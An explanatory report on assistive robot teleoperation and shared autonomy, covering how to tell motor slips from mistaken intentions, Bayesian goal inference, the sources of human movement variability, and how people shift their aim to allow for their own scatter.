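# Telling motor error from mistaken intent when robots learn from and assist human operators

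## What is the difference between a clumsy movement and a wrong intention?

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance or through an interface such as a joystick, a headset or a breath-operated switch. People with severe motor impairments use it to work robot arms fixed to their wheelchairs, and roboticists use it to show robots how to do a task. The interface usually has far fewer channels than the robot has joints. According to *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the usual input device for a wheelchair-mounted arm has two or three axes, while the arm has up to seven. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a harder case from a competition for users of assistive technology. Samuel Kunz had three usable channels on a QuadStick, a mouth-operated controller, to steer a walking robot with nine degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). He had to switch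 among three control modes, one for walking and two for the arm.

Driving a robot this way is slow and tiring, so engineers often let the robot take over part of the work. In shared autonomy, the person's commands and the robot's decisions together determine the motion. A common scheme is a weighted average, in which the arm executes α times the robot's suggested action plus (1 − α) times the person's, so that α = 0 gives the person full control and α = 1 gives it to the robot (Fu, Xu and colleagues, *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, 2026). The robot bases its suggestion on a guess about what the person wants, and the person cannot see that guess. When the guess is wrong, users find out only once the arm has moved well off the path they wanted, according to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026).

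A robot can also learn from the commands it receives. Engineers record a person performing a task through the robot, then use this recording, called a demonstration, to train it. Behaviour cloning trains the robot to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation, so the robot may copy an error as if it were part of the skill. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for goals or rewards that would explain what the person did, so the same error may lead it to infer a goal the person never had.

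A person is steering a robot arm across a kitchen table towards a cup when the arm veers to a medicine bottle beside it. The joystick log could be the same under any of four explanations. The person's hand may have jerked. They may have moved the stick as they meant to, but been wrong about which way it would move the arm. They may have decided to take a tablet, having forgotten the one they took at breakfast. Or the tablet may be due and the person may want it, but the robot's designers left the bottle off the list of things to fetch.

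### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguished these kinds of error long before roboticists needed to. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 real incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, which included only cases that the person or an observer had written down immediately. He therefore knew what people had intended largely from their own accounts. One person poured orange juice into a coffee cup instead of the glass next to it, and another threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Norman left out errors in choosing goals, decision-making and problem-solving.

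Those other errors are mostly what the psychologist James Reason calls mistakes. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they did but still missed the desired outcome, the plan was probably inadequate and the error is a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, while one who calculates a dose with the wrong formula and writes down the result has made a mistake. Reason also warns against judging an error's cause by its damage, because people tend to assume that a fatal error must have been a huge blunder when it was a common slip.

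In this report, a motor error is a difference between the command a person meant to give and the one their body produced. This includes both a tremor that pushes a joystick sideways and a lapse of attention that sends a thumb to the wrong button. Most of Norman's examples are lapses of attention. The person who threw a shirt into the toilet, for instance, aimed accurately. Mistaken intent means that a person gave the command they meant to give, but the goal or plan behind it rested on a false belief or a bad choice.

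A single action can involve both a clumsy movement and a wrong intention. Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, counts failures of execution as slips "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate". For example, a person guiding a robot towards a pill they have already taken might knock the joystick. If the robot corrects only for the knock, it will help them take a second dose by mistake, and do so more efficiently than without the correction.

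### From goal to motion

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models the path from a person's wish to the robot's movement as a chain of steps. For the kitchen table example, with planning as a separate step, the chain is as follows.

| Link | At the kitchen table | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a drink | A false belief or a bad choice leads the person to the wrong goal |
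| Plan | Pass the bottle on the right, then close on the cup | The person does not look far enough ahead and picks a route that cannot work |
| Intended command | Push the stick to the right | The person has the wrong idea of what a push to the right does |
| Measured command | The interface records a push forward and to the right | The hand, the breath or the sensor alters the input |
| Robot motion | The arm moves | Signals arrive late, or the robot's assistance pulls towards the wrong object |

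The robot receives only the measured command, the input that the interface recorded. It cannot observe the intended command, the input the person meant to give. Gopinath and colleagues connect the two with an input distortion model, which specifies the probability of each measured command given each intended command, for one user and one interface.

They also showed that laboratory tests can separate a wrong idea of the controls from a failure of execution. Ten people learned to steer a simulated point robot with a sip-and-puff switch, which responds to hard and soft breaths in and out. In one test, the screen showed a robot action and the participant chose the breath that would produce it, so a wrong answer exposed a gap in knowledge of the controls. In another, the screen showed the name of a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and the participant had to produce it, so a wrong reading exposed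 a failure to carry out a known command. These were real errors, and the experimenters knew the intention because they had prescribed it. In a kitchen, nobody prescribes the intention, and the robot receives the same wrong signal from either kind of failure.

Even errors in the last step, from hand to recorded input, have different causes. Gopinath and colleagues list motor impairment, stress and faulty equipment among them. In work on robot hands, *A Bilateral Teleoperation Framework for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that errors remained despite careful design, due to imperfect hand tracking, the translation of human hand poses into robot ones, delay and human variability. An assistive robot may not need to identify which of these spoiled a command, but anyone using its logs to study human clumsiness does, because human movement varies even when the equipment is perfect.

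Planning errors are the easiest to overlook because each action looks deliberate. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built simulated agents that err in their goals, plans or actions. In their example, someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys seems to have made a mistaken movement, while someone who turns back at the bus stop seems to have had a mistaken plan.

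### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Many shared-autonomy systems guess the person's goal with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability:

P(goal | command) = P(command | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(command)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of a goal before the command arrives. P(command | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would send that command. In Fu and colleagues' account, for instance, it can depend on how closely the person's push lines up with the motion the robot would make towards that goal. P(goal | command) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the command arrives. Dividing by P(command) only makes the posteriors add up to one.

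Suppose the person wants the cup nine times in ten and the bottle once in ten, and the robot records a push towards the bottle. Suppose also that the person would push this way 80 per cent of the time when they wanted the bottle, and 10 per cent of the time when they wanted the cup, because their hand is unsteady. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.09 for the cup and 0.08 for the bottle, so the cup is slightly more likely, at 53 per cent. If the person had a steadier hand and made this error only 1 per cent of the time, the same push would make the bottle 90 per cent likely.

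So the verdict depends on what the designers assume about the person's errors, and those assumptions are part of the likelihood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same point in its mathematics of assistance, where the change in the robot's estimate depends on both the action it observed and the person's whole policy (the rule by which they choose actions).

After each command, the posterior becomes the next prior. If the unsteady user pushes towards the bottle a second time, the probability that they want the bottle rises to 88 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors in the two pushes are independent, which is reasonable for a tremor but not for someone who has the controls backwards and will keep making the same wrong push.

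A robot can use context as a prior when inferring what an operator intends. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a user moving a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop is nearer, but the pot is the more plausible place to pour pasta. The system uses a model trained on images and text to make that kind of judgement. In a study with 13 able-bodied people operating a real robot on set tasks, it reached a success rate of 88.9 per cent, against 76.4 per cent for unaided teleoperation. Assistance based on poorer guesses did worse than no assistance, with success rates of 40.3 per cent when the system guessed the target by closeness and 45.0 per cent when it used Bayesian inference from the input history.

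None of this shows whether a goal is a good one. The robot may correctly infer, with a posterior probability of 99 per cent, that the person wants the bottle, but that doesn't establish whether they should have it.

### Four explanations and the response each calls for

If the hand jerked, the robot should correct the motion. The person still wants the cup, so the robot can help by steering back towards it without asking. Some methods estimate the intended command from the measured one for this purpose.

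If the person misunderstands the controls, a correction gets the arm to the cup but does not fix the misunderstanding. This mistake is easy to make. Wang and colleagues show that under the standard control scheme for wheelchair-mounted arms, the same joystick input turns the gripper differently after the gripper has rotated by 90 degrees. They asked 11 non-disabled participants to aim a laser pointer in the robot's hand at coloured targets set in advance. This took 10.06 seconds on average with the standard scheme and 5.93 seconds with a scheme in which each input had a consistent effect. The improvement is consistent with people having misjudged the standard controls, but the study did not sort errors by kind, so it does not show how often they did.

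The natural response to a user who misunderstands the controls is to explain them. *LAMS* (2025) describes a screen that shows the current mode and the robot movement assigned to each joystick direction, and highlights any assignment that changes. A robot can also reinterpret the user's commands instead. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated what users believed their actions would do, then had the machine take whatever action would produce the result the user expected. Twelve people tried it in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. Their errors were real and the task was known. The estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's true physics did. Gopinath and colleagues object that this approach attributes every poor command to a misunderstanding of the system, and so ignores cases where the user knew the right command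 but failed to carry it out physically.

Psychologists don't classify this case neatly either. In a mode error, a person does the right thing for a state the device is not in. For example, someone typed "edit" into a text editor that was waiting for commands and destroyed the manuscript. Norman counts mode errors as slips, but UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) cites his phrase "a faulty mental model" in its discussion of mistakes. The practical difference is how long the error lasts, since a reminder is enough for someone who forgot the current mode, while someone who never understood the modes has to be taught them.

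When a person's intent is mistaken, the robot should ask a question or give the person information. The arm is going exactly where the person sent it, so there is no motion to correct, and silent compliance may do harm. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates where a person thinks things are, compares this with its own map, and tells the person about misplaced objects that matter for the task. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until the belief blocks the person's progress, as when a character cannot find an apple because it is in the refrigerator. That approach would fail at the kitchen table, because the false belief that a dose is still due would not stop the person from taking the tablet a second time.

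The robot should ask the user before informing them, because the robot may be the one with the false belief. For example, its camera may have mislabelled a water bottle as a medicine bottle. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm that explains why it cannot do what the user wants and then lets the user correct it. If it reports that a drawer is already open, the user can answer that the drawer is closed, and the system changes its record.

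When the person has good reason to want the bottle and the robot did not expect it, the robot should comply. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, treat the human as the team leader who sets the objectives. A robot that uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from a fixed list can fail to follow that lead, because the posterior probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one even when the true goal is missing. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, had a simulated arm follow an ideal path towards a goal missing from the robot's list. The probability of one wrong goal soon rose to almost 1, and a system that shared control according to that probability would have taken all authority away from the user.

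Their remedy is to measure how well the best-fitting goal on the list explains the person's input, and to hand back control when the fit is poor. Fu and colleagues do the same, and also use a language model to propose new goals as the scene changes. In their study, 12 participants spent less time steering the robot than with earlier methods. But a poor fit doesn't always mean that the person's goal is missing from the list. A person with a strong tremor who wants the cup, which is on the list, may also send commands that fit no listed goal well, and this rule would withdraw the robot's help from the user who needs it most.

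## How much do human movements vary, and why?

In the kitchen-table example, the robot's conclusion depends on how often the person accidentally steers it towards the bottle when they want the cup. A designer could estimate that rate by counting a user's misses, but a single rate doesn't capture how misses vary. People miss more often when they hurry, their misses spread further in some directions than in others, and one miss sometimes predicts the next.

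### Speed and accuracy

People take longer to reach a target that is small or far away. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who published it in 1954, relates the duration of a movement to the distance A and the width of the target W:

duration = a + b × log₂(2A ÷ W)

The constants a and b differ between people. The logarithm, called the index of difficulty, rises by one each time the distance doubles or the width halves, which adds b seconds.

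Suppose a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, both within the ranges that *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Al Borno, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) cites for people pointing with a computer mouse. Moving 15 centimetres to a target 3 centimetres wide has an index of difficulty of log₂(10), or 3.32, so it takes 0.60 seconds. If the target is half as wide, the movement takes 0.75 seconds. In the mouse data, b ranged from about 0.04 to 0.20 seconds, so some people needed five times as much extra time as others for the same gain in precision.

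### Noise that grows with the command

Fitts's law describes the trade-off but doesn't explain it. In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed an explanation that is now widely held, according to Al Borno and colleagues. The commands that reach the muscles fluctuate at random, and larger commands fluctuate more, an effect called signal-dependent noise. Fast movements need large commands, so their end points are more spread out. Harris and Wolpert also proposed that the brain plans each movement to minimize the variance of its end point in the time available.

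A simplified calculation, which treats the hand as a frictionless mass moving a fixed distance, shows why the noise has to grow with the command. Halving the duration requires four times the force. If the noise is proportional to the force, the fluctuations are also four times as large but have half as long to push the hand off course, so the variance of the end point doubles and the typical miss grows by about 40 per cent. If the noise were the same size for every command, halving the duration would cut the variance to an eighth, and people would be most accurate when they moved as fast as they could.

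The theory also explains why human movements are smooth. Sudden changes of speed need large commands, which are noisier, so the least variable movement speeds up and slows down gradually. Harris and Wolpert tested this by comparing simulated eye and arm movements with published recordings of real ones.

### Planning and execution

Movements can vary because of noise at two stages. Planning noise arises in the brain while it prepares a movement, and it shifts the aim point, the place where the movement would land on average. Execution noise arises while nerves and muscles carry the movement out, and it scatters the end points around the aim point.

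In *The role of execution noise in movement variability*, Van Beers, Haggard and Wolpert (2004) tried to isolate the variability that arises in executing a movement. They chose visible targets and asked people to reach for them with a hand they could not see, under conditions designed to minimise errors in locating the target and planning the reach. In short reaches in 32 directions, variability was up to twice as large in some directions as in others. In a second experiment, people reached in one direction over four distances. The longer reaches curved, and their end points spread roughly along the last part of the curve rather than along the straight line from start to finish. A combination of signal-dependent noise, noise of constant size and errors in the duration of the motor commands could explain these patterns, but planning noise could not. They concluded that execution accounts for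 at least a large proportion of movement variability in general. That may overstate its share in everyday reaching, because their experiments were designed to minimise the other sources of error.

Other researchers found a source of variation in the brain. Churchland and colleagues reported in 2006 that variations in movement correlate with variations in premotor activity, the brain activity that precedes a movement. *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions* (van Beers, Brenner and Smeets, 2012) reports that these variations appear even when there has been no error to correct. *Fluctuations in Human Corticospinal Activity Prior to Grasp* attributes about half of the trial-to-trial variation in monkeys' reaching speed to such activity. The same study stimulated the motor cortex of people about to grasp an object. Changes in the variability of the response explained at least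 40 per cent of the differences between people in how consistently they timed their grip force, but not differences in how consistent its strength was.

These are correlations. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* points out that to show causation, researchers would have to disturb the preparatory activity and see whether the reach changed to match.

Planning noise and execution noise may both contribute, but on different timescales. *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, a conference report, describes recordings in which a drift lasting minutes accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of the variance in reaches. Activity in the motor areas of the brain predicted this drift well but was only weakly related to the faster variation. This would be expected if planning noise accumulates slowly and execution noise starts afresh with each movement.

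Al Borno and colleagues challenged the link between execution noise and Fitts's law. They simulated an arm with 47 muscles and no motor noise, and used a randomized search program to find commands that would bring the hand to a target. Small targets leave fewer good solutions, so the program tended to return slower movements. Their durations fitted Fitts's law closely (R² = 0.974) and became more variable as the target shrank, as they do in people.

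All the cruder models tested, including one without muscles and one with important muscles missing, also produced Fitts's law. A theory gains little support from reproducing the law, since many different mechanisms can do it. The realistic model did better on a harder test, because it also matched how the durations of human movements varied.

Recordings from a monkey gave some support to the planning account. Its reaches took an average of 461 milliseconds to targets 2 centimetres wide and 661 milliseconds to targets 0.75 centimetres wide. Preparatory brain activity varied less before reaches to the small targets, but explained more of the variation in how long those reaches took. Al Borno and colleagues argue that signal-dependent noise may contribute but is not the only cause.

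These studies do not give a single figure for how much movement variability comes from planning. One estimate is for the speed of monkeys' reaches, another is for differences in timing between people, and a third covers only slow drift.

### Is it noise at all?

*Force variability is mostly not motor noise* (Nagamori, Laine and colleagues, 2021) questions whether nerves and muscles are noisy enough to produce the variation that researchers attribute to them. The argument concerns motor units, each made up of one nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives. A nerve impulse makes the fibres twitch, and when impulses arrive quickly enough, the twitches fuse into a steady pull. Motor noise is supposed to come from irregular timing of the impulses and from the ripple that remains when twitches have not fully fused.

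Much of the earlier support for this idea came from a 1993 computer model that Fuglevand and colleagues built for another purpose, to relate muscle force to electrical activity. In that model, the twitches of most motor units never fuse completely, so the ripple in their force persists at high forces. Nagamori and colleagues built a new model of a shin muscle with 200 motor units. Its twitches fuse as they do in experiments, and it includes a tendon, which stretches and absorbs rapid fluctuations. They gave the model constant commands ranging from 2.5 to 100 per cent of the maximum and measured how much the force fluctuated over ten seconds.

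With perfectly regular impulses, the ripple contributed very little. Irregular impulses mattered more because they produced slow fluctuations that muscle does not smooth out. But the total noise no longer rose steadily with force, and at every force level it was smaller than the variability another group had measured in the same muscle in 11 people. Nagamori and colleagues then removed the tendon, halved the number of motor units and changed their firing rates. None of these changes made the noise grow with force as it does in measurements on people.

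Most of the remaining variability has been attributed to the way the nervous system controls force. A person trying to hold a steady force corrects errors only after a delay, which makes the force rise and fall at about 1 to 2 cycles per second. Reflexes add fluctuations at 5 to 12 cycles per second. Such fluctuations can have a large effect because many motor units share them. If 200 units each fluctuate by the same amount, their total fluctuates 200 times as much as one unit when they fluctuate together, but only about 14 times as much when they fluctuate independently.

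Nagamori and colleagues also cite experiments in which people tried to hold a steady force without seeing how much they were producing. The force drifted down by as much as 20 per cent of the person's maximum. Its short-term fluctuations stayed the same size, although signal-dependent noise should have shrunk as the force fell.

A throwing experiment raises a similar doubt. In *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance*, Sternad, Abe and colleagues (2011) asked students to hit a virtual skittle with a ball on a string, a task in which many combinations of angle and speed succeed. The experiment recorded real errors against a known target. In the version designed to separate speed from tolerance of error, nine students made 900 throws each. They threw at a range of speeds but favoured throws in which a small error did little harm, and their faster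 throws were no more variable than their slower ones. Sternad and colleagues suggest that the task itself channelled the variation into harmless combinations.

Nagamori and colleagues make a strong case against one proposed mechanism, but a weaker one for control as the main source of variability, which they inferred largely by elimination. They simulated one leg muscle holding a constant force, not a reaching arm, and they did not simulate the control loops they hold responsible. They do not deny that variability often grows with force, and they suggest that slow fluctuations in the shared commands may become stronger at higher forces. If so, fast movements would still be less accurate, but for a different reason than Harris and Wolpert gave.

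A robot needs to distinguish noise from corrections. Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, in *Noise in the nervous system*, define noise as random or unpredictable disturbance that is "not part of a signal". A late correction is part of a signal, since the person's nervous system produced it for a purpose. If a joystick drifts right and then moves left, the leftward movement may be the person's attempt to undo the drift, and a robot that discards it as noise will leave the error in place.

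Variability would also change within the same user. Nagamori and colleagues cite evidence that it depends on visual feedback, physical activity and task demands. An error rate measured during a quiet calibration session could therefore be wrong once the user is tired, has a poor view of the gripper or receives help from the robot.

### Errors that people leave alone

Someone wiping a table with a long stroke has to keep the cloth on the table, but it hardly matters if the stroke ends a few centimetres further along. Variation builds up in directions like this because people have little reason to correct it. A correction takes effort, and if noise grows with the motor command, it also adds new noise. Sternad and colleagues note that models that weigh accuracy against the effort of control produce the same pattern. Corrections also depend on how much error the task allows. When something pushes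 a reaching hand sideways, people correct more strongly if the target is narrow than if it is wide, according to *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning*.

Van Beers, Brenner and Smeets examined what happens to errors that people do not correct. Six people reached for a 6-centimetre line 200 times in a row without seeing their hand. After each reach they saw where it had ended, and they earned points for ending close to the line, with every position along it equally good. The errors were real and the task was known, but nobody recorded which point on the line a person was aiming for.

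The researchers measured how well each deviation predicted the next, using the lag-1 autocorrelation. A value of 0 means successive deviations are unrelated, and a value near 1 means each is close to the one before. For a typical participant reaching for a line that pointed away from them, the value was 0.02 for distance from the line and 0.81 for position along it. The same contrast appeared in eye and head movements. The contrast was weaker when the line was an arc around the starting point, where the typical participant's value for position along the arc was 0.12.

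A simple model explains the contrast:

aim point now = previous aim point − B × previous error + planning noise

end point = aim point + execution noise

B is the fraction of each error that the person corrects. It is greater than zero for distance from the line, where corrections stop the aim point from wandering, but zero for position along the line, where each random shift in planning adds to the previous ones. If planning noise makes up 21 per cent of the variance of a single movement, as the researchers assumed in their simulations, the accumulated drift becomes as large as the execution noise after four uncorrected movements.

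People correct only part of an error, even when it matters. An error in aim will recur unless the person adjusts, but adjusting after an error caused by the muscles spoils an aim that was fine. The best fraction to correct therefore depends on the balance between planning noise, which affects the aim, and execution noise, which comes from the muscles. With planning noise of 0.2 degrees and execution noise of 2 degrees, the best fraction in the model is a little under a tenth. If planning noise doubles, it rises to nearly a fifth.

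Van der Vliet, Frens and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related*, found signs of this in 69 healthy people who each made 900 reaches to set targets while holding a robotic handle. On some trials the screen showed the hand's path at a false angle, to measure how much of the error each person corrected. People with more planning noise corrected more, and people with more execution noise corrected less. The researchers could not observe either kind of noise directly, so they inferred both by fitting a model to the reaches.

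### Tremor and other involuntary movement

Tremor is an involuntary, rhythmic shaking, and its rhythm distinguishes it from random noise. A hand that shakes five times a second returns to the same position every 0.2 seconds. A robot that has recorded a few cycles can predict the next one, which is why engineers can design filters for tremor. Unlike an execution error, which belongs to one movement, a tremor can continue through many movements with much the same rhythm.

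However, frequency does not cleanly separate the two. Nagamori and colleagues report that the brain's commands to the muscles normally contain oscillations of 8 to 15 cycles per second, so some rapid fluctuation is not a sign of illness. They also cite studies that link essential tremor, a common movement disorder, to greater variability below 5 cycles per second. Healthy people's late corrections fall in the same range. A filter that removes only fast fluctuations will leave some of the disorder's effects in the signal, and one that also removes slow fluctuations will remove movements the person intended.

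Other involuntary movements may have no rhythm. A sudden jerk may happen only once, leaving no pattern to predict from. A muscle spasm can hold a joystick to one side for several seconds, which may look just like a steady, deliberate push in the robot's log.

### What the interface adds

The same hand movement can produce different commands depending on the interface. *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026) compared two devices for steering a robot arm. A virtual-reality controller makes the arm follow the user's hand, while a SpaceMouse uses the user's input to set the arm's speed. Twenty-five people, most with little experience of robots, tried both devices on four set tasks. Their failures were real, and the experimenters knew what the participants were trying to do.

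| Task | Success with the controller | Success with the SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|
| First slow task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second slow task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
| Pull paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |

The differences were statistically significant on the two fast tasks but not on the two slow ones. Flipping the object takes a sharp flick of the wrist, which the SpaceMouse smooths into a steady turn. The controller transmits the flick, but it also transmits accidental force. When people used the controller to pull out the paper, they often moved the paper but triggered the robot's speed limit. With the SpaceMouse, they frequently triggered the arm's self-collision protection before reaching the paper.

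Everyone used the controller first, so fatigue may have lowered the SpaceMouse scores, though practice on the same tasks could have raised them. Zhou and colleagues did not record the arm's paths, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the failure came from the hand and how much from the device. Misunderstanding may also have contributed, since one participant called rotation with the SpaceMouse "very unpredictable". Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison of joystick schemes does not answer this question either.

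Some interface errors stay much the same until someone adjusts or recalibrates the device, so averaging over many movements will not remove them. For example, *A Bilateral Teleoperation Framework for Dexterous Manipulation* describes a glove-like exoskeleton that measures the operator's finger positions. Small differences in hand size or in how the device sat on the hand caused noticeable errors in those measurements, although the paper gives no figures for them.

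### The signature of an error

These sources of error leave different patterns in a robot's records:

| Source | Size | Direction | Timing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution noise | Often grows with speed and force | Depends on the direction and path of the movement | Starts afresh with each movement | Close to zero between movements |
| Planning noise | Small in one movement, but builds up if uncorrected | Collects where the task allows it | Drifts over minutes | Positive between movements, mainly in directions that do not matter |
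| Late corrections | Change with feedback and task | Opposite to the error before them | About 1 to 2 cycles per second | Negative between an error and its correction |
| Tremor | Differs between people and over time | Back and forth | Regular cycle | Positive after a full cycle, negative after half |
| Poorly fitted interface | Steady until someone adjusts it | Much the same each time | Present from the start of a session | The same error recurs |

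A robot needs a lot of data to detect some of these patterns. Suppose planning noise is again 0.2 degrees and execution noise 2 degrees, the person makes no corrections, and 98 per cent of any shift in aim carries over to the next movement. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then about 0.2, and a robot would need roughly 100 comparable movements to distinguish that from zero with reasonable confidence. It would also need to know the target of each movement to measure the errors, but in a kitchen the robot is usually trying to infer the target.

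Drift is especially easy to mistake for intent. Suppose a person uses the robot to put a cup on a wide shelf ten times, and any spot on the shelf will do. The person has no reason to correct their aim, so it may drift to the right and stay there for several placements. A robot learning from those placements could conclude that the person prefers the cup on the right, although they never chose that spot.

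## Do people allow for their own clumsiness when they aim?

Like drift, deliberate shifts in aim can make a person's average movement miss the place they care about. Someone reaching for a cup beside a full glass of wine may aim for the side of the cup away from the glass, because missing in that direction only means trying again, while missing toward the glass could spill wine on the tablecloth.

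In *Motor control is decision-making*, Wolpert and Landy (2012) treat such a movement as a decision under risk, a choice between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The person has a rough idea of where the glass is, sees it imperfectly and cannot be sure where their hand will land. They also have a loss function, which specifies how bad each outcome would be. The best movement is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Two people who care equally about the tablecloth should therefore aim at different places if one has a steadier hand.

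### Pointing for points

In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested this idea with a game. A touchscreen showed a green circle and a red circle that partly overlapped. Touching the green circle won points, touching the red circle lost points, and touching the overlap did both. Participants had to reach quickly, so they could not place a finger exactly where they wanted.

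In a typical layout described in *Dissecting Bayes* (2024), the green and red circles each had a radius of about 9 millimetres, and their centres were one and a half radii apart. Touching the green circle earned 100 points, and touching the red one lost 100. The participants' touches had an average standard deviation of 3.9 millimetres, so someone who aimed at the centre of the green circle would sometimes hit the red one.

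The participants made real errors and knew how many points were at stake. The experimenters measured each person's scatter on a single target, then calculated the average number of points that person would win from every possible aim point. Wolpert and Landy report that participants chose the aim points with the highest averages, within the limits of measurement.

*Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* (2015) found much the same in 15 adults, who played a similar game with two sizes of penalty and two distances between the circles. A line relating their actual aim points to the best ones had a slope of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the best aim points explained only about half of the variation in the actual ones (R² = 0.52). The adults were right on average, though individuals often aimed too close to the penalty or too far from it.

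These results don't prove that people know their own error rates accurately. *Dissecting Bayes* considers a hypothetical player of the 2003 game who overestimates small probabilities. That player would still aim very close to the best point, so the misjudgement would be very hard to detect from the game.

### How far to aim from a hazard

The calculation is simpler with strips than with circles. Suppose a target strip is 18 millimetres wide and worth G = 100 points. A penalty strip of the same width lies along its right edge, and hitting it loses the person L = 500 points. The person aims s millimetres to the left of the target's centre. As in the model in *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents* (2020), the landing points follow a bell curve around the aim point, with the same standard deviation σ wherever the person aims.

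Moving the aim point slightly further left has two effects. At the left edge, a few movements that would have hit the target now miss it, and each costs the person G. At the right edge, a few movements that would have landed in the penalty strip now hit the target, and each is worth G + L. At the best aim point, the loss and the gain are equal:

G × (height of the bell curve at the left edge) = (G + L) × (height at the right edge)

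If w is half the width of the target, the left edge is w − s from the aim point and the right edge is w + s. Putting these distances into the formula for the bell curve gives:

s ≈ σ² × ln(1 + L ÷ G) ÷ (2w)

The answer is approximate because it ignores the small chance that a movement lands beyond the penalty strip. Here w is 9 millimetres and ln(1 + L ÷ G) is ln(6), or 1.79.

| | Steady person (σ = 4.5 mm) | Unsteady person (σ = 9 mm) |
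|---|---|---|
| Best aim point | 2 mm left of centre | 8 mm left of centre |
| Average points when aiming at the centre | 84 | −10 |
| Average points at the best aim point | 90 | 37 |
| Movements that miss on the left at the best aim point | 6% | 46% |

Doubling the scatter in a person's movements quadruples the shift in their best aim point. The unsteady person should aim almost at the left edge of the target, even though nearly half of their movements will then miss it on that side. An observer who didn't know about the penalty might think this person was clumsy and also had the wrong target in mind, even though this aim point is their best.

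A robot that takes the average landing point as the goal would be wrong by 2 millimetres for the steady person and by 8 for the unsteady one. The error is therefore largest for the user who is likely to need the most help. More data would not fix this. Over 100 movements, the uncertainty in the unsteady person's average falls to 0.9 millimetres, so the robot would assign high confidence to a goal 8 millimetres from the centre of the target.

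The calculation also shows why testing steady people is a weak way to find out whether people know their own scatter. If the steady person underestimated σ by a fifth, they would aim 1.3 millimetres from the centre instead of 2 and lose less than one point per movement, while the unsteady person would lose about five points by making the same mistake. Steady people therefore gain little from judging their scatter correctly, and incur few penalties that could teach them they have misjudged it.

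People make similar allowances outside games with points. Wolpert and Landy cite evidence that people leave more space around an obstacle when their movements are less certain or they see it less clearly. They also open their hand wider to grasp an object they see only from the corner of their eye. Someone steering a robot arm may therefore take a wide path around a glass because they do not trust their control of the arm, even if they would pass much closer with their own hand.

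### Where people choose badly

A designer could try to undo the shift by adding it back to the average landing point. The robot would need to know the user's scatter and how much they want to avoid the hazard. It would also have to assume that the user chose the best aim point, and people often don't.

People choose poorly when a task has several parts. In one experiment that Wolpert and Landy describe, people moved across a surface where some regions cost more per centimetre than others. Their routes earned 30 per cent less, on average, than the best ones.

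Timing shows a similar contrast between simple and complex tasks. People divide a fixed time well between looking at one target and reaching for it, but not between reaches to two targets in turn. *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements* (Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney, 2009) compared how people divided a fixed time between two reaches with the division that would earn the most. People spent too long on the first reach, even when the second target was worth far more, and Wolpert and Landy report that training did little to change this.

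This kind of mistake could easily look like a motor error. Suppose a person using a robot arm takes too long to pick up a cup, then has to hurry to put it down and misses the shelf. The miss is a real motor error, but the person had to hurry because of a bad plan.

People also misjudge the shape of their own scatter. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (2010), Hudson, Tassinari and Landy replaced the target display with a large pattern as each reach began. The pattern sometimes drifted left or right during the reach, triggering a reflex that pulled the hand the same way and widened the scatter from side to side. Participants should then have kept further from penalties at the side of the target than from those above or below it, but they kept about the same distance from both, as though their scatter were equal in all directions. Under the formula for strips, scatter that is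 twice as wide in one direction calls for four times the shift in that direction, so this mistake can lead to large losses.

Many people also take too much risk. When offered a lottery, they tend to treat a small probability as larger than it is. In an equivalent task that depends on their own movements, they tend to treat it as smaller, according to Wolpert and Landy, so they may not allow enough for a rare but serious miss. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (2021) also reports that most participants sought risk.

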